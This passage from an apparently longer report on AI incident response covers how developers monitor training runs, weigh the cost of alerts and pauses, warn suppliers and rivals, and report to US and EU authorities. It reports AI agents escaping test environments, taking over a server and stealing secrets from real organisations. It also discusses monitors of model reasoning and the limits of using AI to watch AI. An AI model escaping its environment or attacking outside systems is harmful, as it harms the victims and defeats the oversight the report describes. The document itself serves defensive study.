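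The rule's value depends on what counts as a false alert. The June responders had an explanation for the scanning, and under time pressure they might have called the alert false for that reason. A stricter standard would require someone to show that the activity was *authorised*. If a reward jumped overnight, they would have to find the approved change that caused it, not just recognise the name of the training job.

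If the rule had applied to the 19 July alert, staff would have had to clear it or pause by 12:33, more than two hours before the theft of the 956 secrets. This is only a calculation from the timeline, since the alert came from an ordinary security tool and staff might have cleared it by mistake.

OpenAI says its new monitoring system, which reads models' written reasoning and actions, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI reached that conclusion after learning what the agents had done. Staff had also received a relevant alert two weeks before the breach, so earlier detection alone might not have prevented it.

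OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the model activity it monitors, although the figure varies widely between jobs. At that rate, a developer that spends $100,000 on generating answers during training would pay about $20,000 more to monitor them. The expense could be worthwhile for agents that can attack other systems, but a small company worried about votes on firm X would probably get more from relabelling and login records.

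False alarms also take up training time. Suppose a team receives ten top-priority alerts a week, can't clear three of them in time, and pauses the run for six hours for each of those three. The run loses 18 of the week's 168 hours, or 11%. After a few months of this, staff may start declaring alerts false just to keep the run going. The developer should count the pauses and review a sample of the alerts that staff cleared.

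Most of this monitoring relies on AI models. Johnson reports that the American agencies caution against relying solely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems, and that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that leading companies had come to do almost exactly that. Companies have little choice but to use AI for the first review because of the volume of data. Under OpenAI's procedure, people review the most serious alerts, but they see only what the monitor sends them.

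OpenAI plans to define who may pause or end an activity, isolate a system, notify those affected and approve a restart, but it hasn't said which people or roles will have that authority. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether a research manager facing a deadline could overrule a security analyst who wants to stop the activity.

The pause had more than one cause. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the new safeguards "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The company had also concluded that an unreleased model, Astra, presented a critical cybersecurity risk, and its policy required a pause for such a risk. The episode shows that a large developer can stop important training for two weeks, but it is weaker evidence that one would do so because of a suspicious reward or a few odd labels.

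### Warning suppliers and other developers

The first warning should go to whoever can still stop the attack, which is the annotation vendor for the three accounts and the supplier for a tampered package or grader. OpenAI reported the server's flaw to JFrog on 6 July, the day after its responders found that agents controlled the server. OpenAI (2026) later added, in its first public statement on the incident, that it was directly notifying the owners of other services whose accounts the models had used.

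Contracts should settle these duties in advance, including how many hours each side has to warn the other and whom to call. Otherwise, a vendor may hesitate to admit that somebody stole its annotators' passwords, because its other customers would hear of it too.

The next group to warn is other developers, since an attacker who has bribed annotators at one vendor can sell votes to rivals of several of that vendor's clients. Developers may be unwilling to exchange lists of suspect accounts, which contain personal data, but they can compare the lists without exchanging them. Each company uses a secret key that the companies share to turn its account and device identifiers into codes, then sends the codes to a third party that doesn't have the key. The third party reports only the codes that appear on both lists. OpenAI and Hugging Face found their connection through a similar overlap, but only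 after they had started talking.

A shared warning might also have helped other companies that summer. Johnson reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and others have said their models, too, escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations.

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting, which people often confuse. Information sharing is an ongoing exchange among developers, researchers and governments, mainly for learning and prevention. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority. A developer can share a suspicion about three accounts on the day it receives an alert, but a formal report may have to meet a legal definition and a deadline.

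Companies in the same industry in the United States have long exchanged security warnings through shared centres. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed one for AI, the AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). In February 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reported, an official at CISA, the American civilian cybersecurity agency, said that a draft memo was going through the government and that there was no timeline. The centre does not appear to have launched by early December. A separate organisation in Florida has used the same name since October 2025, according to the press release *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches* (EIN Presswire, 2025), so developers should check which one they are dealing with.

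*Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, published by the technology industry's centre, IT-ISAC, argues that companies should use the information-sharing centres they already have. IT-ISAC has an obvious interest in that answer, but it is still practical advice for a developer with a warning to send this week.

CISA has also published an AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, which explains how AI companies can share information about incidents, a process CISA describes as voluntary. The playbook grew out of a government and industry exercise, and SecurityWeek reported that CISA planned a second exercise to test it. CISA's role has since become less certain. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported on 2 November that public discussion of the administration's new AI task force had left CISA out. A developer that intends to follow the playbook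 should confirm now that someone at CISA will respond to incident reports.

### Reporting to governments

In the United States, this kind of reporting is still largely voluntary. NIST, NSA and CISA's ten practices include notifying the government and sharing information publicly, but none is compulsory. On 12 November the AI task force discussed national standards under which developers would report safety incidents. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, describes the standards as possible approaches that nobody had yet adopted.

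The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share signs of cyber threats with one another and with the government, and protects them from liability for specified kinds of monitoring and sharing. It is due to expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it. It also covers some evidence of label manipulation more clearly than other evidence. Login records from stolen accounts look like ordinary signs of a cyber threat, but a list of legitimate logins followed by suspicious votes may not, so a developer should ask a lawyer before sharing such a list.

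The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, do not apply until December 2027.

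These duties would probably not cover the votes about X. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to health or property, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A chatbot that is too favorable to one company does not obviously cause any of these, and a developer with 100,000 labels is unlikely to have a model large enough for the duty to apply. However, if the intruder also read annotators' personal details, EU data-protection law may require the developer to notify a regulator within 72 hours.

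Authorities are therefore likely to hear about attacks that have already done great harm, but to hear much less about small successful attacks that other developers could learn from.

### Why companies hold back

A developer whose training has been manipulated can often save money by keeping quiet. Suppose that publishing a warning costs the developer $100,000 in lost customers and legal fees, and saves ten other developers a $40,000 training run each. The others save $400,000 in total, but the developer that issued the warning gets none of that benefit. A developer that looks hard for manipulation also finds more of it, so it may appear less safe than a competitor that never looks.

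Legal fears also discourage developers from warning others. Customers may sue over biased answers, annotators may object to the use of their records, and someone the developer wrongly accuses may claim defamation, as the former ByteDance intern reportedly did. At the task force's November meeting, members discussed how to let operators of critical infrastructure disclose attacks without worrying about legal consequences.

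Companies also want to protect their methods. OpenAI gave the METR and Redwood investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but it retained the right to remove non-public information from what they published, and it withheld some figures as intellectual property. The investigators write that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they explicitly say so. They also say that some of their judgements about drafting and redaction were influenced by an awareness that harsh scrutiny might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but their openness about this shows how much an outside investigator depends on the company's goodwill when no law requires access.

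A limited warning avoids many of these problems. The developer can say which kind of signal someone may have manipulated, between which dates, how it noticed, and how another company could check for the same thing. It can also say how confident it is and promise to correct the warning if it turns out to be false, while leaving out annotators' names, the exact thresholds of its detection rules, and the text of private conversations.

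It should also leave out who was behind the votes unless it has evidence, since votes in X's favour don't prove that X bought them. Deciding whether to tell X is harder, because X may have records that help the investigation, or it may be the culprit. The developer can wait until it has preserved the evidence and closed the accounts, when X would have little opportunity to interfere.
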